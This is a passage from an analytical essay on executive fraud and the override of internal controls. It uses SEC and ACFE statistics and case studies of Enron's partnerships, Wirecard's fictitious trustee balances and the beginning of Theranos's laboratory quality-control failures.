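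The SEC named individuals at 342 of these companies. It named the chief executive at 246 (72%), the chief financial officer at 222 (65%), and at least one of them at 305 (89%), which implies that it named both at 163 (48%). An earlier study with the same title, *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and Hermanson, 1999), examined about 200 companies chosen at random from nearly 300 in the releases of 1987 to 1997. The chief executive was named in 72% of those cases, the chief financial officer in 43%, and at least one of them in 83%, which implies that both were named in about 32%. The share for chief executives did not change between the two periods, but the share for chief financial officers rose. Chief financial officers may have become more involved in fraud, or the SEC may have pursued them more often.

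The SEC rarely named the executives alone. In the later period it also named controllers in 34% of cases, other vice presidents in 38% and lower-level staff in 23%.

Being named by the SEC is much weaker evidence than a conviction. The 89% includes people whom the SEC accused only of lesser violations, and most of those named neither admitted nor denied guilt. Within two years of the SEC's last release on each fraud, prosecutors had indicted 21% of the chief executives and 17% of the chief financial officers. Courts convicted 64% of the indicted chief executives and 75% of the indicted chief financial officers, or about 13% of the full group in each case. Some guilty executives never face a criminal trial, so 13% is too low an estimate of how many took part. The true share of chief executives is probably between 13% and 72%, and the releases don't allow a narrower estimate.

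The SEC also chooses which cases to pursue. Its staff is limited, so it may prefer cases it expects to win. Beasley and colleagues also warn that it may target top executives more often than their subordinates. That would raise the executives' share of cases without any change in who commits fraud.

Most of these frauds involved false figures rather than stolen money. Companies booked revenue improperly in 61% of cases and overstated other assets in 51%, while only 14% involved theft of assets. The median fraud lasted 24 months, up from 21 in the earlier period, and the longest lasted 15 years. Only 13% lasted less than a year. An executive who inflates one quarter's profit usually has to inflate the next quarter's too to hide the drop, so most of these schemes required people to keep making or accepting false figures for years.

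Most of the companies were much smaller than WorldCom, with median assets of $93 million before the fraud began. The chief executive of a company that size is likely to know the books well, which may be partly why the SEC named so many chief executives.

### Boards that looked alike

If weak boards let executives commit fraud, companies with fraud should have weaker boards than companies without it. Beasley and colleagues tested this by pairing 203 of the fraud companies with similar companies that had no known fraud. The companies in each pair traded on the same stock exchange and were in similar industries, and most were close in size. The data covered the first year of the fraud and came from proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before a vote.

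| Feature | Fraud companies | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside directors with no disclosed ties, as a share of the board | 60% | 63% |
| Chief executive also chairs the board | 70% | 68% |
| Audit committee consists entirely of such outside directors | 64% | 67% |
| Audit committee meetings per year | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Audit committee members who joined after the chief executive took office | 77% | 75% |
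| Company discloses an internal audit function | 32% | 29% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but a few others were. Company insiders held 30% of board seats at fraud companies and 25% at the matched ones. For frauds that began between 2001 and 2004, after the exchanges had tightened their rules on boards, the gap was only two points and no longer significant. Some differences were the opposite of what one would expect. Boards of fraud companies met more often (7.7 times a year against 6.6), perhaps because their companies were in financial trouble, and their audit committees had slightly more members with a background in accounting or finance. The researchers compared dozens of features and accepted a 10% chance of a false positive on each, so a few such differences could be due to chance.

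Beasley and colleagues' study of 1987–1997 had found much weaker boards. Most audit committees met about once a year, a quarter of the companies had no audit committee, and insiders or people with ties to the company held about 60% of board seats. But the study covered only companies with fraud, and honest companies of the same size and period may have had boards that were just as weak.

The later comparison cannot rule out that boards make a difference. Only 52 pairs cover the years after the rules changed, too few to detect a moderate effect. The exchanges had also pushed all companies towards the same board structure, which left less variation to study. Proxy statements give the number of meetings but not whether anyone at them contradicted the chief executive. Roughly three-quarters of audit committee members in both groups had joined after the chief executive took office, so they may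 have owed him their seats even if they counted as independent. The comparison does show that fraud can occur at a company whose board meets the formal standards.

Two features outside the boardroom separated the groups somewhat better. Between the last accounts issued before the fraud and the last fraudulent ones, 26% of fraud companies changed their auditor, against 12% of matched companies. An executive may have wanted an auditor who would ask fewer questions, or a worried auditor may have left. Fraud companies were also more likely to disclose deals with their own directors, officers or other related parties (79% against 71%). Neither feature is much use as a warning sign on its own, because many companies without known fraud did the same.

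### Whether control reports give warning

Since late 2004, larger American public companies have needed an auditor's opinion on their internal controls under Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Most of the frauds in the SEC releases were over by then, so Beasley and colleagues found only 22 annual opinions that covered a year with fraud. None of them gave early warning of a misstatement. In ten, the auditor judged the controls effective. In another ten, the auditor judged them ineffective, but only after the company had corrected its accounts or begun to. In the last two, the auditor first judged the controls effective and changed the opinion when the company restated its results.

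Twenty-two opinions is a very small sample, and all of them concern companies with fraud. Testing whether a bad report predicts fraud also requires looking at honest companies that received bad reports. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017) did this in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* and found that companies whose auditors had reported material weaknesses were significantly more likely to have a fraud come to light later. They considered two explanations. Weak controls may give managers more opportunity to commit fraud, or managers who tolerate weak controls may also care less about honest reporting.

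An example with invented numbers shows that the two findings are compatible. Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies are hiding a fraud, and auditors report material weaknesses at 5 of those 20 and at 98 of the 980 honest companies.

| Auditor's report | Companies | Hiding a fraud | Share hiding a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material weakness | 103 | 5 | 4.9% |
| No material weakness | 897 | 15 | 1.7% |

A company with a reported material weakness is almost three times as likely to be hiding a fraud, so an investor can reasonably treat the weakness as a reason to look harder, even though 95% of such companies are honest. A clean report is a much weaker reason for reassurance, especially about override, since 15 of the 20 frauds are at companies with clean reports.

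### Fraud of every kind

The 16% comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that surveys fraud investigators every two years. The ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job to enrich oneself by deliberately misusing the employer's resources. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), examiners each described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories.

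| Perpetrator's position | Share of cases | Median loss | Mean loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | $890,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | $1,183,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | $4,198,000 | 23 months |

The median loss from an executive's fraud was more than nine times that from an employee's. Executives' schemes ran nearly three times as long and cost about $20,700 a month, against $6,300 for employees', and these two factors contributed about equally to the difference. The monthly losses were higher because executives control larger sums. Their schemes would be expected to last longer if executives can override the controls that would expose them, but executives might also be better at choosing schemes that are hard to detect.

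The mean losses give a better idea of what executives cost in total. Multiplying the mean loss at each rank by the number of cases suggests that owners and executives caused about 44% of all losses, although they committed only 16% of the frauds. This figure is rough because the ACFE capped the most extreme losses before calculating the means, and for financial statement fraud it counted the size of the misstatement, which can be far more than anyone lost.

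### Why 89% and 16% do not conflict

The two figures cover different crimes. About 90% of the ACFE's cases involved the theft or misuse of an employer's assets, and only 6% involved financial statement fraud. A warehouse worker can steal stock, but he has little reason to inflate his company's reported profit and no access to the accounts. Top executives have both the reason and the access, because lenders and shareholders judge them by that profit and the people who prepare the accounts work for them.

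In the ACFE data, executives and upper management also account for a disproportionate share of financial statement fraud. Among the eight departments with the most cases, they accounted for 198 of 1,558 cases, or 13%. But 20% of their cases included financial statement fraud, compared with 9% in accounting and 3% in operations. They therefore accounted for about 40 of the roughly 105 financial statement frauds in the eight departments, or 38%.

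This is still far below 89%, and the method of counting explains some of the remaining gap. The ACFE asked about the rank and department of the main perpetrator, while Beasley and colleagues counted a case if the SEC named the chief executive or chief financial officer at all. If a sales manager ran a fraud and the chief financial officer failed to stop it, the case could therefore count towards the 89% but not the 16%. Also, only a quarter of the ACFE's cases came from public companies, whereas all the SEC cases did.

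The SEC can also pursue a chief executive more easily than many of the examiners who answered the survey can, because it investigates from outside the company. Of those examiners, 59% worked in-house for a single employer, so one who suspected the chief executive would be investigating her own boss. ACFE respondents reported that victim organisations dismissed 75% of the employees who committed fraud but only 52% of the owners and executives. They also reported that 12% of the owners and executives received no internal punishment, compared with 2% of employees. Some owners had nobody above them who could dismiss them, but an organisation that is slow to punish its leaders may also be slow to investigate them. So although the 89% may be too high, the 16% is probably too low.

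Neither figure gives the chance that a particular executive is committing fraud. The 89% means that when the SEC finds false accounts, it usually also accuses a top executive. But it accused only 347 companies over ten years, out of many thousands that filed accounts.

### What the ACFE's override figure measures

The ACFE also asked examiners to name the main control weakness behind each fraud. A third chose a lack of internal controls, 19% chose "override of existing internal controls", and 18% chose a lack of management review. The 19% covers perpetrators of every rank, so it does not measure the frequency of management override. Override was the main weakness in 19% to 20% of cases whether the perpetrator was an employee, a manager or an executive. Employees and managers committed 82% of the frauds, so they were responsible for most of the overrides. For example, an accounts clerk who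 enters a colleague's password to approve his own invoice gets past an existing control without using any authority over the people who operate it.

Counting only owners and executives gives about 3% of all cases (20% of 16%). That is no better as a measure of management override, because examiners could give only one main weakness per case. For owners and executives, 20% of the answers were a poor tone at the top, which was not among the top three answers for other ranks. If a chief executive bullies his staff into paying false invoices, an examiner might reasonably put the case under either tone or override. Some of the cases under "lack of internal controls" may also involve a leader who kept controls from being set up, but the survey doesn't identify them.

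### Controls and losses

For each of 18 anti-fraud controls, ACFE compared organisations that had the control with organisations that lacked it. Those with the control had lower median losses in all 18 comparisons, by 37% on average, and shorter frauds in 17. The table gives some of the results.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% |
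| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% |
| Hotline for reports | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
| External audit of internal controls over financial reporting | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
| Independent audit committee | $100,000 | $125,000 | 20% |

These are associations, and they may overstate the controls' effect. An organisation that runs surprise audits probably takes fraud seriously in other ways too. It may also catch many small thefts that a careless organisation would miss, which would lower its median loss even if its large frauds were just as large. On the other hand, the survey covers only frauds that happened, so the figures leave out any fraud the controls prevented.

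These figures are also weak evidence about executives, because the comparison combines all ranks and more than four-fifths of the perpetrators were employees or managers. Management review has the largest effect in the table, but managers carry it out on people below them. The audit committee, which is supposed to oversee the managers, has one of the smallest effects. That does not make audit committees useless, since their purpose is not to catch thefts by junior staff.

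Frauds committed by owners caused a median loss of $200,000 to $225,000 in organisations that trained their staff or managers to recognise fraud, and $500,000 in those that did not. Training might help because tips exposed 43% of all the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. An owner can overrule employees but may not know which of them have recognised the fraud. However, employees who reported to a person instead of using a formal channel most often chose their direct supervisor, who may take orders from the executive committing the fraud. The difference in losses may also arise because owners who agree to such training steal less to begin with.

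### Frauds that nobody finds

These figures cover only detected frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates how many go undetected, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of both Enron and WorldCom. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors in 2002. Investors, journalists and regulators also examined them more closely than other companies, and more of their frauds came to light as a result.

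Suppose the same share *f* of companies is committing fraud in both groups. Normal scrutiny exposes a fraction *d* of the frauds, and the closer scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposes a larger fraction *D*. The rate of exposed fraud is then *f* × *d* among ordinary companies and *f* × *D* among the former clients. Dividing the first rate by the second cancels *f* and leaves *d*/*D*. Since *D* cannot be more than 1, *d* cannot be more than this ratio. Dyck and colleagues put the ratio at about one third, so at least two out of three frauds stay hidden in normal times. They estimated that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in any given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

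The weak point is the assumption that *f* was the same in both groups. If Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies, that would explain some of the extra frauds, and the estimate of hidden fraud would be too high.

Hidden frauds probably involve executives more often than detected ones do. Among frauds that examiners found, those by executives lasted longest, so executives' share of the schemes running at any given moment is higher than 16%. If schemes start at a steady rate and the ACFE medians stand in for average durations, owners and executives would be behind about 29% of the schemes in progress. This calculation still leaves out schemes that are never discovered, and an executive who controls the records and the investigators is well placed to run one.

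The board in the earlier example began with a 5% suspicion of its executive. For a large public company, these estimates make 10% a defensible starting point, though securities fraud is a broad category and not every case needs ten helpers. If the directors start at 10% and ten hand-picked helpers stay silent, they should lower their estimate only to about 8%.

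## Enron and Wirecard

Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, both collapsed after reporting money they did not have, but their controls failed in different ways. Enron's directors voted to let the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, run partnerships that traded with the company, although they knew this would give him a conflict of interest. At Wirecard, the outside auditor accepted false evidence of large cash balances in Asia.

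### The exception for Fastow

Enron was the seventh largest public company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Five weeks earlier, its board had set up a committee to investigate Fastow's partnerships. Powers, Troubh and Winokur's *Report of Investigation* (2002) became known as the Powers Report. William Powers and Raymond Troubh joined the board only after the losses became public. Herbert Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee when it recommended one of the partnerships, so he took no part in the passages that judge the directors. The committee could not compel anyone to testify, Fastow declined to answer most questions, and the committee had no access to the partnerships' own files.

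Enron's code of conduct barred employees from holding a financial or managerial role in a business like the partnership LJM1 unless the chairman and chief executive, Kenneth Lay, decided that it would not harm the company. In June 1999 Fastow asked Lay for that decision so that he could run LJM1, which would protect Enron against a fall in the value of its shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Enron had paid $10 million for the shares, which were by then worth about $300 million, but it could not sell them before the end of the year. Insuring them with an ordinary bank would have been impossible or far too expensive. Fastow told Lay that he did not want the role but needed to take it to attract investors. The board approved the plan on June 28.

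In October Fastow proposed a much larger partnership, LJM2, to buy assets that Enron wanted to sell. Managers argued that sales to it would be quick and cheap to complete because Fastow already knew the assets. The board agreed unanimously, and LJM2 raised commitments of $394 million, apparently from about 50 investors. According to its offering document, Fastow's access to information about Enron's investments would "contribute to superior returns". The knowledge that managers had cited as a benefit to Enron therefore also gave him an advantage over the company he was supposed to serve.

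COSO treats disclosure as an outward sign that distinguishes management intervention from override. By that sign, the exception Enron's directors made for Fastow was intervention. He told them about his conflict of interest, they discussed it, and the minutes record their reasons. They broke no rule, because the code allowed exceptions. But the ban had protected Enron without anyone having to watch Fastow's deals, and the reviews that replaced it would work only if several busy people watched those deals closely.

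### How the reviews worked

The board attached conditions to its approval and added more over the next two years. Powers and colleagues compared these conditions with what people did.

| Review the board expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, approves every LJM deal | He had no procedure for identifying them all and gave them less scrutiny than the board believed |
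| Richard Buy, the chief risk officer, approves every LJM deal | He took a narrow view of his role and did not make sure that anyone examined the economic terms carefully |
| Jeffrey Skilling, the president and later chief executive, also reviews deals | He was almost entirely uninvolved and described his role as minimal |
| The audit committee, later joined by the finance committee, reviews all deals once a year | Managers gave brief presentations, with little examination of the terms |
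| The compensation committee reviews what Fastow earns from LJM | It never did, and nobody asked him for the amount until October 2001 |

Enron's rules required a deal to get past two senior officers, a president and a board committee, but no manager took overall responsibility. Each reviewer may have assumed that another was checking whether Enron was getting a fair price.

The people negotiating the deals were not independent of Fastow either. Michael Kopper, who worked for him at Enron, negotiated for LJM2. Jeffrey McMahon, Enron's treasurer, also reported to Fastow. McMahon told the investigators that he went to Skilling in March 2000 with serious concerns, including that Fastow was pressuring Enron employees who were negotiating with LJM. Skilling disputed parts of this account, but McMahon had what he described as notes from the time. If McMahon was right, Skilling learned that the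 controls were failing and apparently did nothing. McMahon did not raise the matter with Lay or the board.

Fastow also gave some employees a reason to be grateful to him. That same month, he, Kopper and several others invested in a partnership called Southampton Place, which shared in the profits when Enron ended the Rhythms deal early. A Fastow family foundation put in $25,000 and received $4.5 million about two months later. Ben Glisan, an accountant in the finance group, and Kristina Mordaunt, an Enron lawyer, each put in $5,800 and received about $1 million. Fastow had told the board that he would not profit from the Enron shares in the Rhythms deal. The investigators found no sign that anyone had obtained the permission the code required.

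### Raptor I

Enron could treat a company it had set up as an outsider only if an independent owner controlled it and supplied at least 3% of its assets, and that money had to stay at risk. LJM2 played the independent owner in four such companies, the Raptors. They were supposed to take over the risk that Enron's investments in other businesses would lose value. The first, Talon, began in April 2000, and its finances worked as follows:

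1. LJM2 put in $30 million in cash. Enron put in $1,000 in cash, a promise to pay $50 million, and its own shares and rights to shares, worth about $537 million on the market.
2. Talon could not sell the shares for three years, so Enron valued them at about 35% less, or $350 million. Talon gave Enron a note for $400 million in return for the shares and the promise.
3. Enron added the $187 million discount to LJM2's $30 million and concluded that Talon could absorb losses of almost $217 million.
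4. Enron paid Talon $41 million for a put option, the right to sell it about 7.2 million Enron shares at $57.50 each in October. The shares then stood at $68.
5. In August, at Fastow's suggestion, Causey agreed to settle the option early. Talon returned $4 million to Enron and paid LJM2 $41 million.

The option made little commercial sense, because Enron was betting that its own share price would fall and Talon could not have paid much if it did. Apart from Enron's shares, Talon had only $71 million, about $10 for each share covered, so the protection ran out once the share price fell to around $47. Powers and colleagues concluded that the option's apparent purpose was to get money to LJM2. In less than four months LJM2 had recovered its $30 million and made $11 million more, an annualised return of 193% by its own calculation. Yet Enron still treated the original $30 million as at risk in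 its accounts, because it classed the payment as a distribution of profit.

Talon could now start hedging. If one of Enron's investments fell by $100 million, Enron would record the loss. It would also record as income the $100 million that Talon owed it under the hedge, so its reported profit would not change. But Talon would have to pay mostly with Enron shares. About 86% of its supposed capacity to absorb losses was the gap between two valuations of those shares. Once Talon owed $100 million, a fall of roughly a fifth in Enron's share price would have used up its remaining capacity.

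Enron's managers gave written approval for Talon between May 22 and June 12, weeks after the date on the closing documents. The approval sheet listed Kopper as LJM2's negotiator and disclosed the $41 million payment. A related form listed Glisan as Enron's negotiator, at about the time he collected his $1 million from Southampton. He later said Fastow never asked him for a favour in return. Glisan, Causey and Buy signed the approval sheet, but the line for Skilling's signature was blank.

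From the third quarter of 2000 to the third quarter of 2001, Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion, before a charge for closing down the four Raptors. Without the $1.1 billion it recorded from the Raptors, the figure would have been $429 million.

By early 2001 Enron's investments and share price were falling, and two of the Raptors could no longer cover what they owed. Enron faced a charge of more than $500 million. Instead of taking the charge, its managers gave the Raptors rights to over $800 million of Enron stock just before the quarter ended. The board had approved three of the Raptors, but it had not approved this transaction and apparently was not told about it.

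### What Enron's directors knew

Fastow's group did not always ask permission. Kopper had run another partnership, Chewco, since 1997, and Powers and colleagues found no evidence that Lay or the board knew of his part in it. Kopper and a friend received more than $10 million on an investment of $125,000. In September 2001 Enron also paid Chewco $2.6 million to cover taxes. An in-house lawyer said he had told Fastow clearly that Enron did not owe the money, and Fastow had replied that Skilling wanted it paid. Skilling did not recall such a conversation. If the lawyer's account is right, this was ordinary management override, because an executive used his position to push through a payment that a control had correctly stopped.

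The directors' share of the blame depends on how much managers hid from them. Powers and colleagues concluded that the board failed in its duties by not asking more questions, but did not fault it for what it had no chance to learn, including Kopper's role and the size of Fastow's profits, which totaled at least $30 million. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) is harsher, finding that the board "knowingly allowed" high-risk accounting and ignored several years of warnings.

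The subcommittee had stronger evidence on this point, since it could issue subpoenas and its staff interviewed 13 past and present directors. But it was also writing for a public angry about lost savings. The finance committee heard in May 2000 that the Raptor plan carried a risk of "accounting scrutiny", but also that Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, was comfortable with the plan. Directors who are not accountants could reasonably give Andersen's view some weight. However, Robert Jaedicke, the chairman of Enron's audit committee, had been an accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school, so he was well qualified to ask why Enron would hedge its investments with its own shares.

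Andersen was a poor source of reassurance. It had helped to design the Raptors and, according to Enron's records, billed $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco deals on top of its audit fees. The Senate subcommittee criticised the board for letting Enron's auditor also provide internal audit and consulting services. According to Powers and colleagues, an internal Andersen email from February 2001 recorded concern about Enron's disclosure of the partnerships. A week later, the partner in charge told the audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the required disclosures for adequacy and would give a clean opinion.

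### Wirecard's third-party business

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants, a business known as acquiring. It said that partner companies did this work for it in some countries, mainly in Asia. If a gambling site there took a €100 card payment, the partner would process it, keep a fee and owe Wirecard a commission for bringing in the customer. Wirecard did not collect all the money it was supposedly owed, and said that much of it was in escrow accounts, which a trustee holds on someone else's behalf. According to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026), Wirecard booked most of this business through three partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines.

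These arrangements left an auditor with little independent evidence. Neither the customers' payments nor the cash passed through Wirecard's own bank accounts, so proof that they existed had to come from the partners and the trustee. Wirecard later said it had given one group of investigators contracts, invoices, statements of account, annual accounts, and letters in which partners and trustees confirmed the balances. The company argued in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that these papers verified the revenue to the standard of a normal audit.

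The papers agreed with one another, but that is weak evidence if the people who wrote them were working together. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a balance is fake. Assume that a bank would always confirm a real balance and would wrongly confirm a fake one 1% of the time. If the bank confirms the balance, the auditor can lower the estimate to about 0.05%. Now suppose the confirmation comes from a trustee who, if the balance is fake, is probably part of the scheme and would confirm it 95% of the time. The auditor should then lower the estimate only to 4.8%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a signed letter from outside the company can be almost worthless as evidence.

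The accounting firm EY gave Wirecard clean audit opinions, and Germany's parliament appointed a special investigator to examine those audits. His report was secret, but Bloomberg's *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator* cites a person familiar with it. According to that person, the investigator found about 11 occasions on which EY had failed to take steps that could have uncovered the fraud, and he considered much of the evidence unreliable because it came from Wirecard's own statements rather than from neutral parties such as banks. This account rests on one anonymous source, but it fits what happened when other accountants looked for the same money.

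### What KPMG could not confirm

After the *Financial Times* published allegations of false accounting, Wirecard hired a second firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG's *Report on the independent special investigation*, dated April 27, 2020, covered the third-party business and several other parts of the company. KPMG could not establish that the transactions of 2016 to 2018 had taken place. According to NZ Herald's *KPMG unable to verify Wirecard's third-party profits*, this was because outside companies held the data and had not cooperated.

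The Finanser's *Wirecard versus The Financial Times* (2020) recounts that KPMG also never saw original bank records for €1 billion of payments. The trustee for the main accounts ended his relationship with Wirecard shortly after the investigation began and did not cooperate afterwards. Wirecard's managers delivered some documents months late. Smith, a journalist at Investing.com, reported that they also failed to give KPMG a final declaration that the information they had provided was complete.

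Wirecard announced that the investigation had found no incriminating evidence of false accounts. This was close to literally true, but misleading. KPMG had found no proof of manipulation, but it had not been able to see the records in which such proof would appear. A partner in Asia might refuse to open its books to protect its customers, but it is much harder to find an innocent reason why a company could not produce bank records for €1 billion of its own money over six months.

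Seven weeks after KPMG's report, a direct check failed to confirm the balances. On June 18, 2020, Wirecard disclosed that EY could not get enough evidence for €1.9 billion in trustee accounts and that there were signs of false confirmations. Four days later, according to BTW Media, Wirecard's board said that the money probably did not exist. The company filed for insolvency that same week. According to The Irish Times (2023), about half of its reported revenue had not existed either.

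EY defended itself by saying it had been the victim of a "collusive fraud", in a statement quoted in The Millennial Source's *Germany's APAS drops the hammer on Wirecard's auditor, EY* (2023). Auditing standards accept that collusion can deceive a careful auditor, but Germany's audit regulator, APAS, concluded that EY had not been careful enough. APAS (2023) examined EY's working papers and communications, along with witness accounts, and found breaches of professional duty in the audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018.

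The regulator fined EY €500,000 and five of its auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. It also barred the firm from taking on new audits of public-interest companies in Germany for two years, though EY could renew existing contracts, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. Another seven auditors gave up their licences, which ended the proceedings against them. The regulator did not decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently, so its ruling does not settle what the firm owes to investors. The ruling does show that EY's claim of collusion, even if true, does not fully excuse the firm.

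### How the supervisor treated critics

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, had a chance to act in January 2019, when the *Financial Times* reported on suspected false accounting in Wirecard's Singapore office. In February BaFin banned investors from making new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, saying it had to protect confidence in the market. In April it filed a criminal complaint against journalists at the newspaper, whom it suspected of helping manipulate the share price. Investors could easily conclude that the authorities had looked into the matter and sided with the company.

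BaFin had some reason to investigate the critics. Short sellers profit when bad news about a company spreads, and some do spread false rumours. But the allegations could be true whatever the critics' motives, and the *Financial Times* had published details that BaFin could have checked.

The Bundestag opened an inquiry into Wirecard on October 1, 2020, and published its final report on June 22, 2021, according to a paper by its research service (2021). The inquiry heard from about 100 witnesses. BloombergQuint quoted lawmakers who blamed "collective supervisory failures", a "siege mentality" towards foreigners and a longing for a German technology champion. They also faulted the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, according to an Associated Press report on MarketBeat (2021). Scholz was running for chancellor that year, so his opponents had an incentive to stress his part in the affair.

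The European securities regulator, ESMA, also found deficiencies in Germany's supervision of Wirecard's financial reporting in its own review. In *Finanzpolitischer Patriotismus* ("Patriotism in financial policy"), Landgraf criticized the Bundestag's report as too gentle, complaining that it left important questions open and did not name everyone responsible. He regarded the close link between BaFin and the Munich public prosecutors as central to how Wirecard escaped for so long.

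Andersen's fees from Enron may have made it less willing to object. BaFin had no such financial interest in Wirecard and was independent of its managers, but it still treated the company's accusers as the more urgent problem.

### The Munich trial

Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, has been on trial in Munich with two other former managers since December 8, 2022. The court had not reached a verdict by early December 2026. Rhein-Zeitung's *Mammutprozess*, a news agency report of December 3, gives December 10 as the date for the prosecutors' closing speech and January 14, 2027, as the planned date for the verdict, though further delays are possible.

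Some facts no longer depend on the verdict. In a separate civil case, a Munich court declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void because they materially overstated its assets. BTW Media points out that the court did not need to decide whether anyone had forged the bank confirmations. Braun himself accepts that there was large-scale fraud at Wirecard.

The prosecutors allege that Braun was the main culprit and that he and his accomplices invented revenue for years so that a loss-making company could keep borrowing from banks. They put the damage at about €3 billion, while the judges are using a figure of at least €747 million for sentencing, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*. The prosecutors' main witness is Oliver Bellenhaus, a co-defendant who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai. He has largely confirmed the charges and says that Braun knew and took part. Bellenhaus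 testifies as an insider, but he can also hope for a lighter sentence by cooperating. The third defendant, Wirecard's former chief accountant, denies having taken part.

Braun says he knew nothing. He maintains that the third-party business was real and that a group around Jan Marsalek, the former sales chief, stole its profits. Marsalek disappeared in 2020 and has never appeared as a witness. In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said the evidence gave no indication that the business had existed or that anyone had embezzled money from it. In December 2025 a higher court had already found strong suspicion against Braun. Braun has not been convicted, but these statements make an acquittal unlikely.

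EY's audit evidence was worthless on either side's account, but the outcome of the trial affects what Wirecard can show about management override. Prosecutors say that Braun, the chief executive, defeated his own company's controls with the help of subordinates and outsiders. Braun says that another member of the management board did so, and that he was among the people deceived.

### The two failures compared

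| | Enron | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|
| Which control existed | A ban on conflicts of interest, then reviews of each LJM deal | A yearly audit that relied on confirmations of the cash |
| Who defeated it | The board waived the ban; Fastow hid his profits; the reviewers did little | Bellenhaus has confessed; Braun denies the charges; Marsalek is missing |
| Which outsider could have known | Andersen and LJM2's investors | The banks that supposedly held the money |
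| What exposed it | Falling share prices, then press reports | Journalists, KPMG's failed checks and EY's refusal to accept the evidence |

Outsiders knew some things about Enron that its directors did not. Investors in LJM2 learned from its offering document that Kopper and Glisan would help Fastow manage the partnership, but Powers and colleagues found no evidence that anyone told the board this. The investors had no reason to complain, since the arrangement was supposed to make them money. Andersen understood the structure better than almost anyone, but it was earning fees from the arrangement. The facts came out only because the Raptors depended on Enron's share price. When the price fell far enough, Enron had to close them, and it announced a loss of $544 million on October 16, 2001. An employee, Sherron Watkins, had written to Lay about the accounting two months earlier.

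At Wirecard, the outsiders who knew the truth had nothing to gain from hiding it. A bank can immediately confirm whether an account exists and how much it holds, but someone has to ask the bank directly rather than go through the company or its trustee. The scheme did not depend on a share price, so it might have lasted much longer if journalists had not kept writing about it.

The remedies differ too. More documents would not have protected Enron unless its reviewers read them critically. The Senate subcommittee recommended that companies prohibit deals with businesses their senior staff own or run. Every organisation needs some exceptions to its rules, as COSO accepts, but Fastow's was unlike a manager's waiver of the rule on quotations to hire pumps during a flood, which ends when the flood does. His lasted for two years and more than 20 deals, each of which gave him a new reason to put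 his own interests first. A board that wanted to keep such an arrangement could at least have paid outside experts to check the price of every deal, as Powers and colleagues suggested.

If EY, Wirecard's auditor, had obtained the balances directly from the banks in 2016, it would have learned that the money was missing. This check would have worked whichever executive was lying, so EY did not need to judge anyone's character.

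## Theranos and the override of laboratory quality controls

Theranos was an American blood-testing company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003 and ran until 2018. It claimed it could run hundreds of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Ramesh Balwani, Holmes's romantic partner, joined in 2009, became president and chief operating officer, and oversaw the laboratory that tested patients' blood. Unlike the accounting controls at Enron and Wirecard, a blood laboratory's controls are meant to stop it from sending out results without good reason to trust them.

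Theranos began testing for customers of Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, in September 2013. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2018), the company's own analyser, which staff called the Edison, never ran more than about 12 of the 200 or more tests on offer. Theranos ran another 50 to 60 on other makers' machines, which its engineers had modified to accept small samples. It ran the rest on ordinary equipment or sent them to other laboratories. Holmes showed visiting pharmacy executives rows of a newer device, the miniLab, which never tested a patient's blood.

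### What the law requires of a laboratory

American laboratories that test patients must follow rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, enforces them. On each day of testing, staff must run quality-control samples of known concentration and check that the machine's results fall within an acceptable range. For many tests the laboratory must also take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside programme sends it samples without revealing what they contain, the laboratory tests them by its routine methods, and the programme grades the results. Inspectors visit from time to time, and CMS can suspend a laboratory's certificate.

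Each laboratory also needs a qualified director. The current rule, in the eCFR's *§ 493.1445 Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities*, makes the director responsible for quality control, for proficiency testing, and for ensuring that the laboratory reports patients' results "only when the system is functioning properly". Directors can delegate the work but remain responsible for it. Formally, a director can stop a laboratory from reporting results even if its owner objects, but the owner chooses and pays the director and can replace them.

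### Failed quality-control runs

Erika Cheung joined Theranos straight from college and tested patients' samples on the Edison from October 2013 to April 2014. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviewed the criminal cases, summarises her testimony in its *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025). She said the Edison failed its quality-control checks so often, and on so many different tests, that she considered it "highly unreliable", and she estimated that about one in four checks failed. Laboratories often set the acceptable range at two standard deviations either side of the expected value. A machine that works properly falls outside that range about 5% of the time by chance, so Cheung's rough estimate is about five times the expected rate.

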